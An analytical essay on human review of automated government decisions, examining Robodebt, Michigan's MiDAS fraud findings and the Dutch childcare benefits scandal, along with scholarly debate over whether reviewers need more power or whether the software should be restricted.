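In May 2020 the government promised to refund debts that it had based wholly or partly on averaging and to cancel those still unpaid. It returned 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people. The debts totalled 1.751 billion dollars, which in Carney's account covers both repayments and cancellations.

Those people also brought a class action for compensation, which the government settled in November 2020 for 112 million dollars. After the inquiry uncovered new information, the claimants obtained a second settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, more than six years after the scheme stopped raising these debts. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the package is worth 548.5 million dollars, of which about 125,000 registered claimants share 475 million,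 an average of 3,800 dollars each. The total cost to the government now exceeds 2.4 billion dollars, whereas the budget package that launched the scheme was supposed to save 1.7 billion over five years.

Compensation can leave people on benefits with smaller payments, since a lump sum may count as income. In September 2026 the government introduced a bill to exempt the money from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament had passed it by 18 September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The company that funded the class action is still disputing its own payout in the appeals court, as Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

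### Would stronger reviewers have stopped Robodebt?

First-line reviewers would probably have prevented most of the wrong debts. An officer with the old powers to contact recipients and question employers would have seen that the person in the example had no job for half the year. This is good evidence for the authority test, provided the officer has time to investigate.

But the scheme could not have existed in that form. The department had identified 866,857 discrepancies for the scheme's first three financial years. Officers reviewing 20,000 files a year would have needed 43 years to get through them. The expected savings depended on removing officers from the process, so restoring proper review would have required a far smaller programme or thousands of extra staff. Requiring a person to review each file limits how much damage a bad rule can do in a week, even if that person never questions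 the rule. Baum and Laux are right that this limit is different from oversight, but it would have protected many people.

Giving tribunal members more power over individual debts would have achieved much less, because they could already cancel a debt completely, and they did. A power to pause collection during an appeal would have helped only the very few people who appealed.

Making the department choose, within a fixed period, between appealing a ruling and applying it to everyone in the same position would be safer than letting any tribunal member suspend the whole scheme, because members can be wrong and may disagree with each other. The first rulings against averaging date from 2017, so such a rule could have ended the practice about two years earlier. It would also have forced the legal question into a public hearing, where a department confident in its method should have been willing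 to defend it.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). The software compared what claimants and employers had reported and treated differences as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it could spread income evenly over a period, in this case the 13 weeks of a quarter. Someone who earned 6,500 US dollars in the first five weeks, lost the job and truthfully reported no income afterwards would appear to have earned 500 dollars every week.

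The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. It included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. If they didn't reply within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud by default. Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered message or a difference between two wage figures can't establish that.

The agency demanded the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times their amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some demands reached $187,000. People lost their homes, and marriages broke up.

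The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. It later re-examined the findings from the preceding two years and reported separate error rates for those in which a person had played some part.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings re-examined | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

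The error rate was much lower in cases with some human involvement, which is encouraging for supporters of case-by-case review. The comparison is only rough, because the agency did not assign cases at random, and "some human involvement" could mean anything from a telephone call to a glance at a screen. But even if involving staff in every automated case had cut the error rate to 44%, the number of people wrongly accused in those cases would have fallen from 34,200 to about 17,700, which would have been a great improvement but still a scandal.

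More power for the individual reviewers might have reduced the errors further. An employee who had to speak to each claimant and write down the evidence of intent would have rejected many of these accusations. A right to overrule the software would have helped less if the employee had only the wage figures and an unanswered questionnaire to work from. The published error rates do not show which description fits the staff involved.

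The fault was easy to find at the level of the system. If someone had properly investigated 20 randomly chosen automated findings in the first few months, about 17 would probably have turned out to be wrong. A reviewer with no special technical knowledge could have done this in a week or two. It would have needed a manager who wanted to know the results and was willing to suspend automated findings if the results were bad. The agency could have suspended them without stopping unemployment payments, so the suspension would have harmed few people.

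The courts dealt with the damage much later. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the agency had seized before withdrawing its accusation, sued in 2015 with other claimants. They argued that the state had taken their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. The state replied that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit started when the agency seized the money, not when it sent its earlier notices.

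In July 2022 the court ruled four to three that the claimants could sue the state for damages over a breach of their rights under the Michigan constitution. The state agreed that October to settle for $20 million. Besides compensating the claimants, *Bauserman* gives agencies a financial reason to look for faults early. But it is a slow safeguard. The settlement came seven years after the lawsuit began, and the automated findings had stopped before most of the legal argument took place.

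### Who sees enough cases to judge a system

The main objection to giving reviewers power over the system is that they see too little of it. Suppose an agency's 100 caseworkers each review 100 flags a month, and the wage error causes 300 of those 10,000 flags. A typical caseworker sees three of them and has no reason to suspect more than ordinary mistakes. Another caseworker, whose area has a large employer that paid its staff late, sees 15 and concludes that the software is useless.

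Letting every caseworker suspend the system would therefore be reckless. If an agency had 100 caseworkers, and each independently had a 1% chance of stopping the system by mistake in any month, there would be at least one mistaken stop in about 63% of months.

The reports should go to a body that sees all of them. If caseworkers notice and report only a third of the 300 errors, that body receives 100 reports with the same cause in one month. It can then search the payment records for every family with a single month of unusually high wages, including those whose caseworkers noticed nothing. It should also investigate a random sample of flags, because reports cover only the mistakes that someone recognised. In Michigan, the sample alone would have been enough to reveal the problem. Ben Green's proposal for institutional oversight also moves responsibility upwards, though he starts by doubting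 whether human reviewers can do the job.

Under this reply, each reviewer no longer needs the power to suspend the system but still needs the power to escalate. For a duty to answer to be useful, whoever receives the escalation would have to reply in writing, with reasons, by a fixed date. The duty would also have to specify what happens to affected cases in the meantime.

Australia has introduced part of this. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, can refer systemic issues to ministers, heads of departments and a revived Administrative Review Council. Carney explains that a department then has three months to tell the Council what it has done. He calls this a considerable advance, but notes that nothing except public embarrassment guarantees that the department will meet the deadline or fix the problem.

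At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 notices a week, a department could also send 260,000 more in the three months before its answer was due. If a programme takes money from people, it would be sensible to suspend the disputed calculation as soon as the tribunal refers it, because the government can usually collect a genuine debt three months later. A system that pays people needs a different rule, such as continuing the last undisputed payment, because stopping payments would hurt the people it is meant to help.

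Recent experience with the Australian reforms is mixed. The tribunal's first referral, in December 2024, concerned the way the department had assigned earnings to particular fortnights. The Council declined to hold an inquiry, but the department had suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly. In another programme, appeals to the tribunal did not reveal that automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments were inconsistent with the law. The department noticed the problem itself and paused the cancellations, though Carney says it did so very late.

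The department may also learn less from appeals than one would expect. The Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Issues Paper* says that the person appealing is usually the only party in the tribunal's first review, so the department can lose a case without any of its staff having heard the argument. The department's absence has the advantage of keeping hearings informal for people without lawyers, but it increases the need for a reliable system for reading the rulings and passing them on.

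Some governments will hear the argument and still refuse. Carney describes how British ministers left Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, unchanged after adverse findings about how it treated irregular earnings. They argued successfully that rebuilding the system would cost too much. A duty to answer cannot prevent a refusal, but it at least produces a decision that voters and courts can examine, which Robodebt's tribunal members never received.

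The body that receives the reports should not depend on the savings the system is supposed to produce. It also needs its own lawyers and access to the underlying files, given what happened to the Ombudsman in 2017. The inquiry recommended stronger powers to obtain information and a legal duty on departments to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman's investigations. For the benefits agency, this might mean a small unit outside the payments department that can read any file, investigate its own random sample and order the wage rule suspended before the next monthly run.

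## The view that no grant of power makes human review reliable

A unit that can suspend the wage rule still needs people who notice when the rule is wrong, and the caseworker and the judge must also be able to spot errors. Sceptics doubt that people can do this reliably, whatever powers they hold. They give two reasons, which are easy to confuse. The first is that reviewers miss the system's mistakes. The second is that reviewers who do step in often replace correct results with wrong ones.

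Two rates distinguish these complaints. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer changes, and the false reversal rate is the share of correct outputs they change. Suppose the benefits software flags 1,000 families, and timid caseworkers have a hit rate of 10% and a false reversal rate of 1%, while bold ones have rates of 50% and 10%.

| Wrong flags before review | Wrong results after timid review | Wrong results after bold review |
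|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 99 | 140 |
| 300 of 1,000 | 277 | 220 |

Timid caseworkers hardly change the total number of errors. Bold ones reduce errors in the poor system but increase them in the good one, where they correct 50 of the 100 wrong flags but cancel 90 of the 900 correct ones. An agency might still prefer bold caseworkers because they halve the number of entitled families who lose money, even though they also cause more overpayments.

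### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

The incapacity argument is central to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), which examines 41 policy documents from around the world. They include 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about disputed American risk-scoring tools used in criminal justice and child protection. Twenty of the 41 restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

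Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can escape a rule on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Judges and social workers usually have discretion already, and most studies find that people override algorithms at the wrong moments. On "meaningful" input, Green argues that authority alone rarely improves decisions, explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

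Green also argues that oversight rules do harm, because they make faulty systems look acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but let judges consult it because they could depart from the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it changes none. He thinks the court should have asked whether the program was good enough to show to judges at all.

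Examples like this show that institutions defend doubtful systems by pointing to a human reviewer, but not that they would have abandoned the systems without one. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud software went ahead with very little human review, so governments evidently don't always need this defense. Green's charge is stronger under a law like Article 22, where a system's legality can depend on having a human reviewer.

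### The person who takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot prevent mistakes may still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology by shifting responsibility to the nearest operator, who had little control over the system.

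One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and they mishandled a recoverable stall. American news reports focused on the pilots and mentioned lower down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, which is poor preparation for taking over in an emergency.

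Green describes a similar reaction in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have seen the fault and that investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer when the story became public. She expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Errors in benefits decisions usually come to light slowly, so caseworkers may be somewhat safer from blame than pilots. But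 a caseworker is easier to blame if the log shows they had a "cancel" button and didn't use it than if they never had the button. Powers that exist only on paper can therefore leave the reviewer worse off without helping the family.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

Several of these problems reappear in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which lists twelve assumptions that organisations wrongly make:

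- about the technology, that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected and will hand unusual cases to a person;
- about people working with systems, that automation leaves their judgement unaffected, that a supervised decision is not automated, that reviewers have authority to decide, that people and machines do better together, that reviewers have the tools to override, that explanations improve oversight, and that review makes up for a weak system;
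- about the reviewers, that they know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

Only two of the twelve assumptions, those about authority and tools, directly concern power. In one of the report's examples, England's exams regulator used an algorithm in 2020 that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so more power might have helped. Most of the other assumptions could still be false for a reviewer who held all five powers.

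The assumption about unusual cases best fits the family's case. The EDPS suggests that welfare software should detect when income records conflict with what people declared and refer those cases to a person. The benefits software did detect such a conflict, but classed it as a sign of ineligibility instead of a reason for doubt.

The report is less convincing on Robodebt, its example of wrong intentions. It says staff who could override debt notices approved them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Those targets may well have mattered, but the scheme had removed officers from most of the process, so better intentions among the remaining staff would have affected only some cases.

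### Why discretion can make decisions worse

The argument against discretion grew out of a long comparison between experts and formulas. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which both had predicted the same outcomes, such as how patients would respond to treatment. The formulas, which combined the information by a fixed rule, did at least as well as the experts, who combined it in their heads. By 1996 there were 136 such studies, and Meehl wrote in a preface that year, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% favoured the experts.

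Formulas outperform experts in large part because people are inconsistent. A person may judge the same facts differently on different days, while a formula gives the same answer every time. Experts often believe they make up for this by seeing patterns a formula would miss, but Faust (1989), in *Data integration in legal evaluations*, describes that belief as largely an illusion. People struggle to detect patterns among even two or three variables, and simple formulas can usually reproduce the judgements that experts attribute to complex reasoning. Giving experts more information does not necessarily help either. According to CogSci Summaries, formulas still did better in studies that let experts use any information they liked.

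In one well-known exception, a formula correctly predicts that someone goes to the cinema every Friday, but on Thursday that person breaks a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. But people given this freedom may see exceptions far too often. A caseworker might accept one parent's explanation because it sounds sincere and reject another's because it sounds rehearsed, though neither impression may have much to do with entitlement. Levitina warns that reviewers may also add their own bias to the decisions they oversee, and Green cites research in which American judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

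This evidence has limits that matter for benefits. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, states the finding for predictions of a numerical outcome, such as a student's grades, from numerical information. A caseworker who asks for a payslip to find out whether the January wages were overdue is checking a fact about the past, not relying on intuition. Many of the studies also compared a formula with an expert working separately, whereas an agency needs to know whether adding a reviewer to the formula helps. *Betting Against the Odds* describes the power of staff to override risk scores in the treatment of offenders as important but largely understudied. Reviewers should also defer to a formula only if someone has shown that it works. Most of Michigan's automated fraud findings were wrong, so limiting a reviewer's freedom to reject them would have been a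 mistake.

### Restrict the system or limit the reviewer

If reviewers cannot catch errors, the agency should not use a system that relies on them to do so. It must improve the software, restrict it to harmless tasks or drop it. If reviewers introduce errors into a good system, the agency should keep the system and restrict the reviewers, for example by requiring a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each change. The claim that human review doesn't work therefore cannot guide policy until someone has measured how good the software is.

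Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm in a published report before adopting it. The proposal would ban some uses outright, and he mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For the rest, the agency would consider how far the decision requires individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
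|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Checking income against a fixed limit needs little discretion, but software that mistakes one late payment for a permanent rise in income is not trustworthy. Under Green's scheme, people should make the decisions until the agency has fixed the software. The software could then do most of the work, and Green accepts that too much human involvement might at that point make decisions worse. He uses both sceptical arguments, but for different systems.

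If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also show that the combination works. Green would require the agency to test it first with members of the public in a laboratory, then with caseworkers, and to have a plan for monitoring them once the system is running. An elected body or a public consultation would have to approve the report before the agency could begin. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

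Under such a procedure, Robodebt's designers would have faced awkward questions about whether averaging was legal. The procedure would depend on an honest report, though publishing it would at least let outside lawyers and welfare groups check it. The main drawback is delay, which is hard to justify for a small change to a sound system. Green would apply the procedure only above a certain level of risk.

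Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, is more willing to rely on machines. He finds no general justification for a right to a human decision and suggests that people should usually have a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He mentions that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, replaced a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes with human judgement, which found them at a far lower rate. The example is a good warning about replacing software because people dislike it, but it concerns decisions about pipes, not about people who may have an explanation to offer or a claim to a hearing.

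### Facts the software never had

Defenders of review can point to cases the software could not have gotten right. Huq recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) recommends an override for cases like this, where data errors or unusual facts make a rule unreliable. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that software tends to leave out whatever is hard to quantify, which changes the nature of the decision, although they agree that people often review its output badly.

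Green would respond that if software ignores something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the software. That works for the overdue wages once the agency knows about them, but not for circumstances nobody has thought of, and somebody has to discover the first case. A narrower power would also partly satisfy those who distrust discretion. Caseworkers could cancel a flag only after recording a new fact, such as the date on a payslip, and not because a parent seemed honest.

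An agency could test whether this kind of review helps by assigning flagged files at random to three groups. The software alone would decide the first, caseworkers would review the second from the file, and caseworkers would have to telephone the families in the third. Investigators who did not know which group a file came from would then establish what each family was entitled to. If the third group had no fewer wrong results than the first, this defence of review would fail, at least for that agency. If only the third group had fewer, the benefit would come from telephoning the families.

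### A hearing even when accuracy does not improve

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human judgement on grounds that the accuracy studies do not address. He appeals to individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, because software gives the same result to everyone whose recorded details match. More data makes the groups of matching people smaller, but the software still treats everyone within a group alike.

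This is mainly a moral claim, so a lower error rate could not refute it. A parent might reasonably want someone to listen even if listening changes the outcome in only one case out of 100. Huq considers people's interests in taking part and receiving reasons, and concludes that they do not justify a general right to a human decision. The case for a hearing is much stronger when the question is whether repaying a debt would cause unreasonable hardship than when it is whether income exceeded a limit, because there is far more to weigh. This is true even if the software predicts hardship fairly well.

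Binns also acknowledges that individual treatment can conflict with consistency and non-discrimination, and that people may receive it unequally. For example, parents who write confident letters could get a caseworker's full attention while others get the software's answer. An agency can check for this by comparing who gets a hearing and what happens afterwards, so part of the argument is empirical.

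A hearing also requires power, because the parents haven't really been given one if the person listening to them can't change the result. Individual justice therefore requires at least the power to reverse a decision, even though reversals may not make decisions more accurate on average.

### Whether better conditions would help

The remaining reply is that many reviewers fail because they have three minutes per file, little training and a manager who dislikes overrides. The EDPS (2026) says in its checklist on human intervention that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on how an organisation designs it and carries it out. Its 2025 report recommends stable jobs, enough time and protection for staff who override the system, which would make little sense if reliable review were impossible.

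Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. He sees promise in having reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer, or in giving them tools for analysing a case instead of a recommendation, but he doubts that such measures can fully solve the problem. Agencies adopt software because it outperforms people in some respect, and then ask the same people to judge when it is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983. It is greatest when the reviewer has only the same data as the software, and smaller when the reviewer can get other information, as a caseworker can by telephoning the family.

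A seeded error test, which slips known wrong outputs into reviewers' work, could settle much of this dispute. An agency could give one group of caseworkers three minutes per file, and give a second group 40 minutes per file, training and a promise that honest mistakes will not count against them. It would have to count both the wrong flags they caught and the correct flags they cancelled. If the second group still missed most of the errors, the incapacity argument would be much stronger. If it caught most of them but also cancelled many correct flags, the case for limiting discretion would be stronger. The agency should set the pass mark beforehand, because otherwise defenders of review can blame every failure on conditions that were not good enough.

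Even an excellent result would not answer all of Green's objections. He argues that some systems violate people's rights however accurately they work, and that effective reviewers would only make these systems harder to oppose. A legislature has to decide whether a system violates rights in this way before anyone trains reviewers for it.

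## Which power was missing in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, staff examined every application that the risk model selected, and families still suffered. That makes the case harder to explain than if reviewers had simply accepted whatever the software flagged. For about a decade, the benefits department of the Dutch tax administration reclaimed whole years of childcare benefit over small mistakes. It also wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Some lost their homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

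The scandal had several causes, although people often blame "the algorithm". They included a rule about repayment, a label that stopped people from repaying at a rate they could afford, the department's use of a risk model, and its investigations of whole groups of parents at once.

### How a small mistake became a large debt

Dutch childcare benefit covers up to 96% of the cost of registered childcare for families on low incomes and about a third for those on high ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The department pays in advance and works out the final amount afterwards. According to the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), its computer system was so inadequate until 2011 that the department could check claims only after awarding the benefit, sometimes five years later. Parents could therefore repeat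 a mistake for years before anyone told them about it.

When the department found an error, such as a missing signature or a contribution the parents had not paid in full, it set the benefit for the whole year to zero. This became known as the "all or nothing" approach.

Suppose a year of childcare cost 12,000 euros and the benefit covered 96% of it, or 11,520 euros. The parents should have paid the other 480 euros but paid only 280. If the department had recalculated the benefit from the 11,800 euros the provider received, it would have reclaimed 192 euros. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it reclaimed the full 11,520 euros, which the parents had already spent on childcare. The rule harmed the poorest families most, because a high earner with the same bill would have received, and could have lost, only about 4,000 euros.

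People who owed the department money could normally ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford. After two years they could stop paying, although the department could still deduct the debt from other benefits and tax refunds for a while. It refused these plans to anyone whose debt it attributed to intent or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, or 480 euros a month in the example. If they fell behind, the department could seize their car or force the sale of their home. It applied the label of intent or gross negligence to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A later random check found that the label was unjustified by present-day standards in 94% of cases.

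For some parents, nobody judged intent before the label was applied. A memo of February 2016 proposed applying it by default to anyone who owed more than 3,000 euros in childcare benefit, so that staff could quickly clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee did not know what had become of the proposal, whereas Amnesty International describes the threshold as actual practice. A later study by the department, now called Dienst Toeslagen, supports Amnesty on the main point. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that there were periods when a debt above a certain amount led directly to the label.

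### The risk model and its reviewers

The risk classification model ran every month from April 2013 to November 2019, before payments went out. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how the department trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application, or change to an existing one, with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores, in principle including everything above 0.8. In total, the model selected about 26,000 childcare applications, an average of about 325 a month.

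One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, but not enough to trigger a check on its own. The department dropped this indicator in 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors. The data protection authority found its use discriminatory, then imposed a fine in December 2021.

The reviewers could not see which indicators had produced a high score, so they could not notice or report that nationality had contributed to it. Hiding the indicators can help, since a reviewer who knows the reason for a score may not check anything else. But these reviewers still knew that the model had picked the file as risky, and childcare benefit has so many conditions that someone who searches a file for mistakes will often find one.

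Even so, staff did not follow the model blindly. Dienst Toeslagen reports that reviews led to a lower benefit or none in 60% to 70% of cases, so staff left the benefit unchanged or raised it in the rest. The clearer problem is that, as in Robodebt and Michigan, failing to reply counted against people. In the study's sample of 100 childcare cases where the review ended with the benefit being stopped, staff had written to 92 of the parents for information, and 88 of those had not replied in full. The law required a reminder before the department could stop the benefit, but only six of the 88 got one. Staff telephoned the parents, or someone else such as the childcare provider, in 15 of the 100 cases.

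Staff treated parents in much the same way when the department had selected them because their benefit was large. In the whole childcare sample, 71 of the 221 parents who had been selected by the model and had not fully replied got a reminder, compared with 14 of 197 in the comparison group. Dienst Toeslagen concludes that parents selected by the model show no sign of having been treated more harshly. The department was studying its own past, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison suggests that the model affected who was checked, while the department's ordinary working methods determined how harsh the check was.

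### Investigations of whole groups

In 2013 it emerged that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect Dutch benefits. The tax administration responded by setting up a team, CAF, to pursue people who organised fraud. In practice, CAF often investigated a childcare organisation, and the department then stopped the benefits of every parent who used it. Sometimes it did so without warning, before anyone had looked at the individual families.

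The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee reports that officials assumed about 80% of the parents in such a group were in the wrong. They had no figures to support this. In the best-known case, CAF 11, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation, but the parents still faced repayment demands.

Staff also searched for people by nationality. Amnesty International reports that a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Staff chose to do this, so explaining the risk model's scores to reviewers would not have prevented it.

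### Pausing payments and debts

Accounts differ on what happened to payments when the model selected a family. Amnesty International writes that selection immediately suspended them. According to Dienst Toeslagen's more precise account, new applicants had to wait, but families who already received the benefit and had reported a change kept getting the old amount until the review was over.

The arrangement for existing recipients was close to what supporters of a pause recommend. A family that asked for more hours of childcare had to wait for the increase but could still pay for the hours it already used. New applicants, however, had to pay the full cost of childcare themselves or do without it, possibly giving up work to do so. The hold kept the department from paying by mistake but did not help parents whom the model had wrongly selected.

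In the group investigations, the department stopped payments before reviewing the files. Similarly, some of its ordinary procedures used a "stop-reminder letter", which gave parents more time to send documents but stopped their benefit at once. By law, the department should have waited until the extra time had run out before stopping the benefit.

A pause on debt collection would probably have prevented more harm than a pause on benefit decisions. Parents waited far too long for answers to their objections, and the department could pursue the debt in the meantime. In the summer of 2019, Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible for the department, already knew that it had wrongly treated the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters, but he agreed that compulsory collection could continue in the other CAF cases. It stopped only in early November, when parliament insisted. Waiting would have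 cost the state little, but a family that lost its house in a forced sale could not easily get it back.

But a pause could only have postponed the damage from the all-or-nothing approach. Afterward, a careful reviewer would have confirmed that the parents in the example had underpaid by 200 euros, and the department would still have demanded 11,520 euros.

### Why reviewers could not reduce a debt

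As the department understood the law, caseworkers lacked the power to replace an extreme outcome with a moderate one. They could decide that a family had made no mistake, but if they found a small mistake, they could not reclaim a correspondingly small amount.

The government could have provided this power from the start. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended a hardship clause that would let the department depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that a department handling so many payments should operate like a machine. Parliament considered adding the clause but passed the law without it.

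The law did not explicitly require all or nothing, though. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the benefit at zero if parents had not paid their own contribution. He replied that it could also reduce the benefit instead, and that each case should be assessed on its merits. He considered setting it at zero no more than "arguable". The department chose to do so anyway and defended that choice in court.

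The Council of State also has a judicial division, the highest court for these cases, which accepted the strict approach. Some lower courts tried a milder interpretation, but it overruled them. In 2012 Frans Weekers, then the responsible state secretary, wanted one group of parents to pay only their missing contributions. After a ruling that December left full recovery in place, his officials told him he no longer had any other legal option, and he gave in.

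On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position. It held that the department had discretion over how much to reclaim, and had to keep the consequences for parents in proportion to the purpose of the decision. Proportionate repayment became official policy on 25 December.

People still disagree about whether the law had allowed this all along, and some put much of the blame on the legislature. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee criticised the government and parliament for adopting highly inflexible legislation, but it also criticised the department and the courts. A later, broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy took a similar view. Its chair, van Nispen (2024), said the legislature had also failed to provide a clear interpretation of Article 26 of the benefits law, which contributed to the all-or-nothing approach.

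Others reply that the department and the courts had enough discretion to treat parents fairly and did not use it. Their legal argument is stronger. The State Advocate had identified this discretion in 2009, and the Council of State recognised it ten years later, although parliament had not changed the repayment rules. The Council has since admitted that for too long it failed to give parents the protection they could expect.

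But a caseworker in 2014 could hardly have relied on this argument, because the highest court had rejected it. In practice, no reviewer had the power to make proportionate decisions. Unlike a "cancel" button that does not work, this power may have existed in law, but everyone had been told that it did not.

Objections and appeals did little to make up for this. Dienst Toeslagen counts 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals among the nearly 93,000 childcare and rent benefit applications that the model selected. Parents who objected often waited a long time, and the staff who handled objections were not independent enough of the person who had made the first decision.

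### Warnings that nobody had to answer

Officials noticed the problem early. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee records several warnings from within the government:

- In August 2013, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs reported that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had not known that the "free childcare" they were offered was against the rules.
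- In late 2014, the tax administration proposed reclaiming only the contribution that parents had failed to pay. Officials at Social Affairs did not want to change the rules, and neither ministry's political leaders pursued the matter.
- In 2015, senior tax officials made a note to involve politicians in the "dilemma" of group investigations that caught innocent parents. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared.

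The Ministry of Finance ran the payments and the Ministry of Social Affairs set the policy. Each could refer a complaint to the other, which made it easier for both to do nothing.

The clearest internal warning came from Sandra Palmen, the department's technical coordinator. In a March 2017 memo, she told the management team that the department had made errors in CAF 11 and argued that it should compensate the parents. The managers decided to keep investigating each parent individually before making any offer. Nobody told Eric Wiebes, the state secretary at the time, about the memo. Parliament received the complete text only in late 2020, after a committee member had read out the legal advice at a public hearing.

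In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on the same affair, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No powerplay, but fair play"). The Ombudsman found that the department had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness and recommended that they receive apologies and compensation, but could not order either. The following month, parliament asked whether parents had suffered unnecessarily, and Wiebes replied in writing that there was no evidence of this, an answer he later called "idiotic".

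Snel, who succeeded him that autumn, apologised only to parents who turned out to have been entitled to the benefit, and left it to them to claim damages. His officials had told him that the department had changed its methods in 2016. He thought CAF 11 was an isolated case and began to doubt this only in March 2019.

Palmen could send a warning but in practice had no power to escalate it. If the managers had been required to reply with reasons within a month and send a copy to State Secretary Wiebes, he would have known about the errors before the Ombudsman's report appeared, though he might still have refused to pay.

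The managers also had a reason not to examine the checks too closely. From 2013 the department received 25 million euros for extra checks, on the condition that it recouped the money every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. Concluding that the checks were too harsh would have put those savings at risk. This supports the argument that reports of a fault should go to a body that does not depend on the system's results.

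A duty to answer would have been less effective against the all-or-nothing rule itself. Weekers, Wiebes and the minister for social affairs all received some indication of how large the repayments were, and none of them changed the rule. The court had approved it, and officials usually presented the problem as fraud. Someone would have needed the power to suspend full recovery until the legal question was settled.

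### Compensation that came late and then went too far

The CAF 11 parents were the first group to receive compensation. By 24 December 2019, nearly three years after Palmen's memo, 280 of the 287 had received it. According to the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee, the government was worried about the legal risks and the expense of setting a precedent. The immediate cost of compensating these parents had not been the obstacle.

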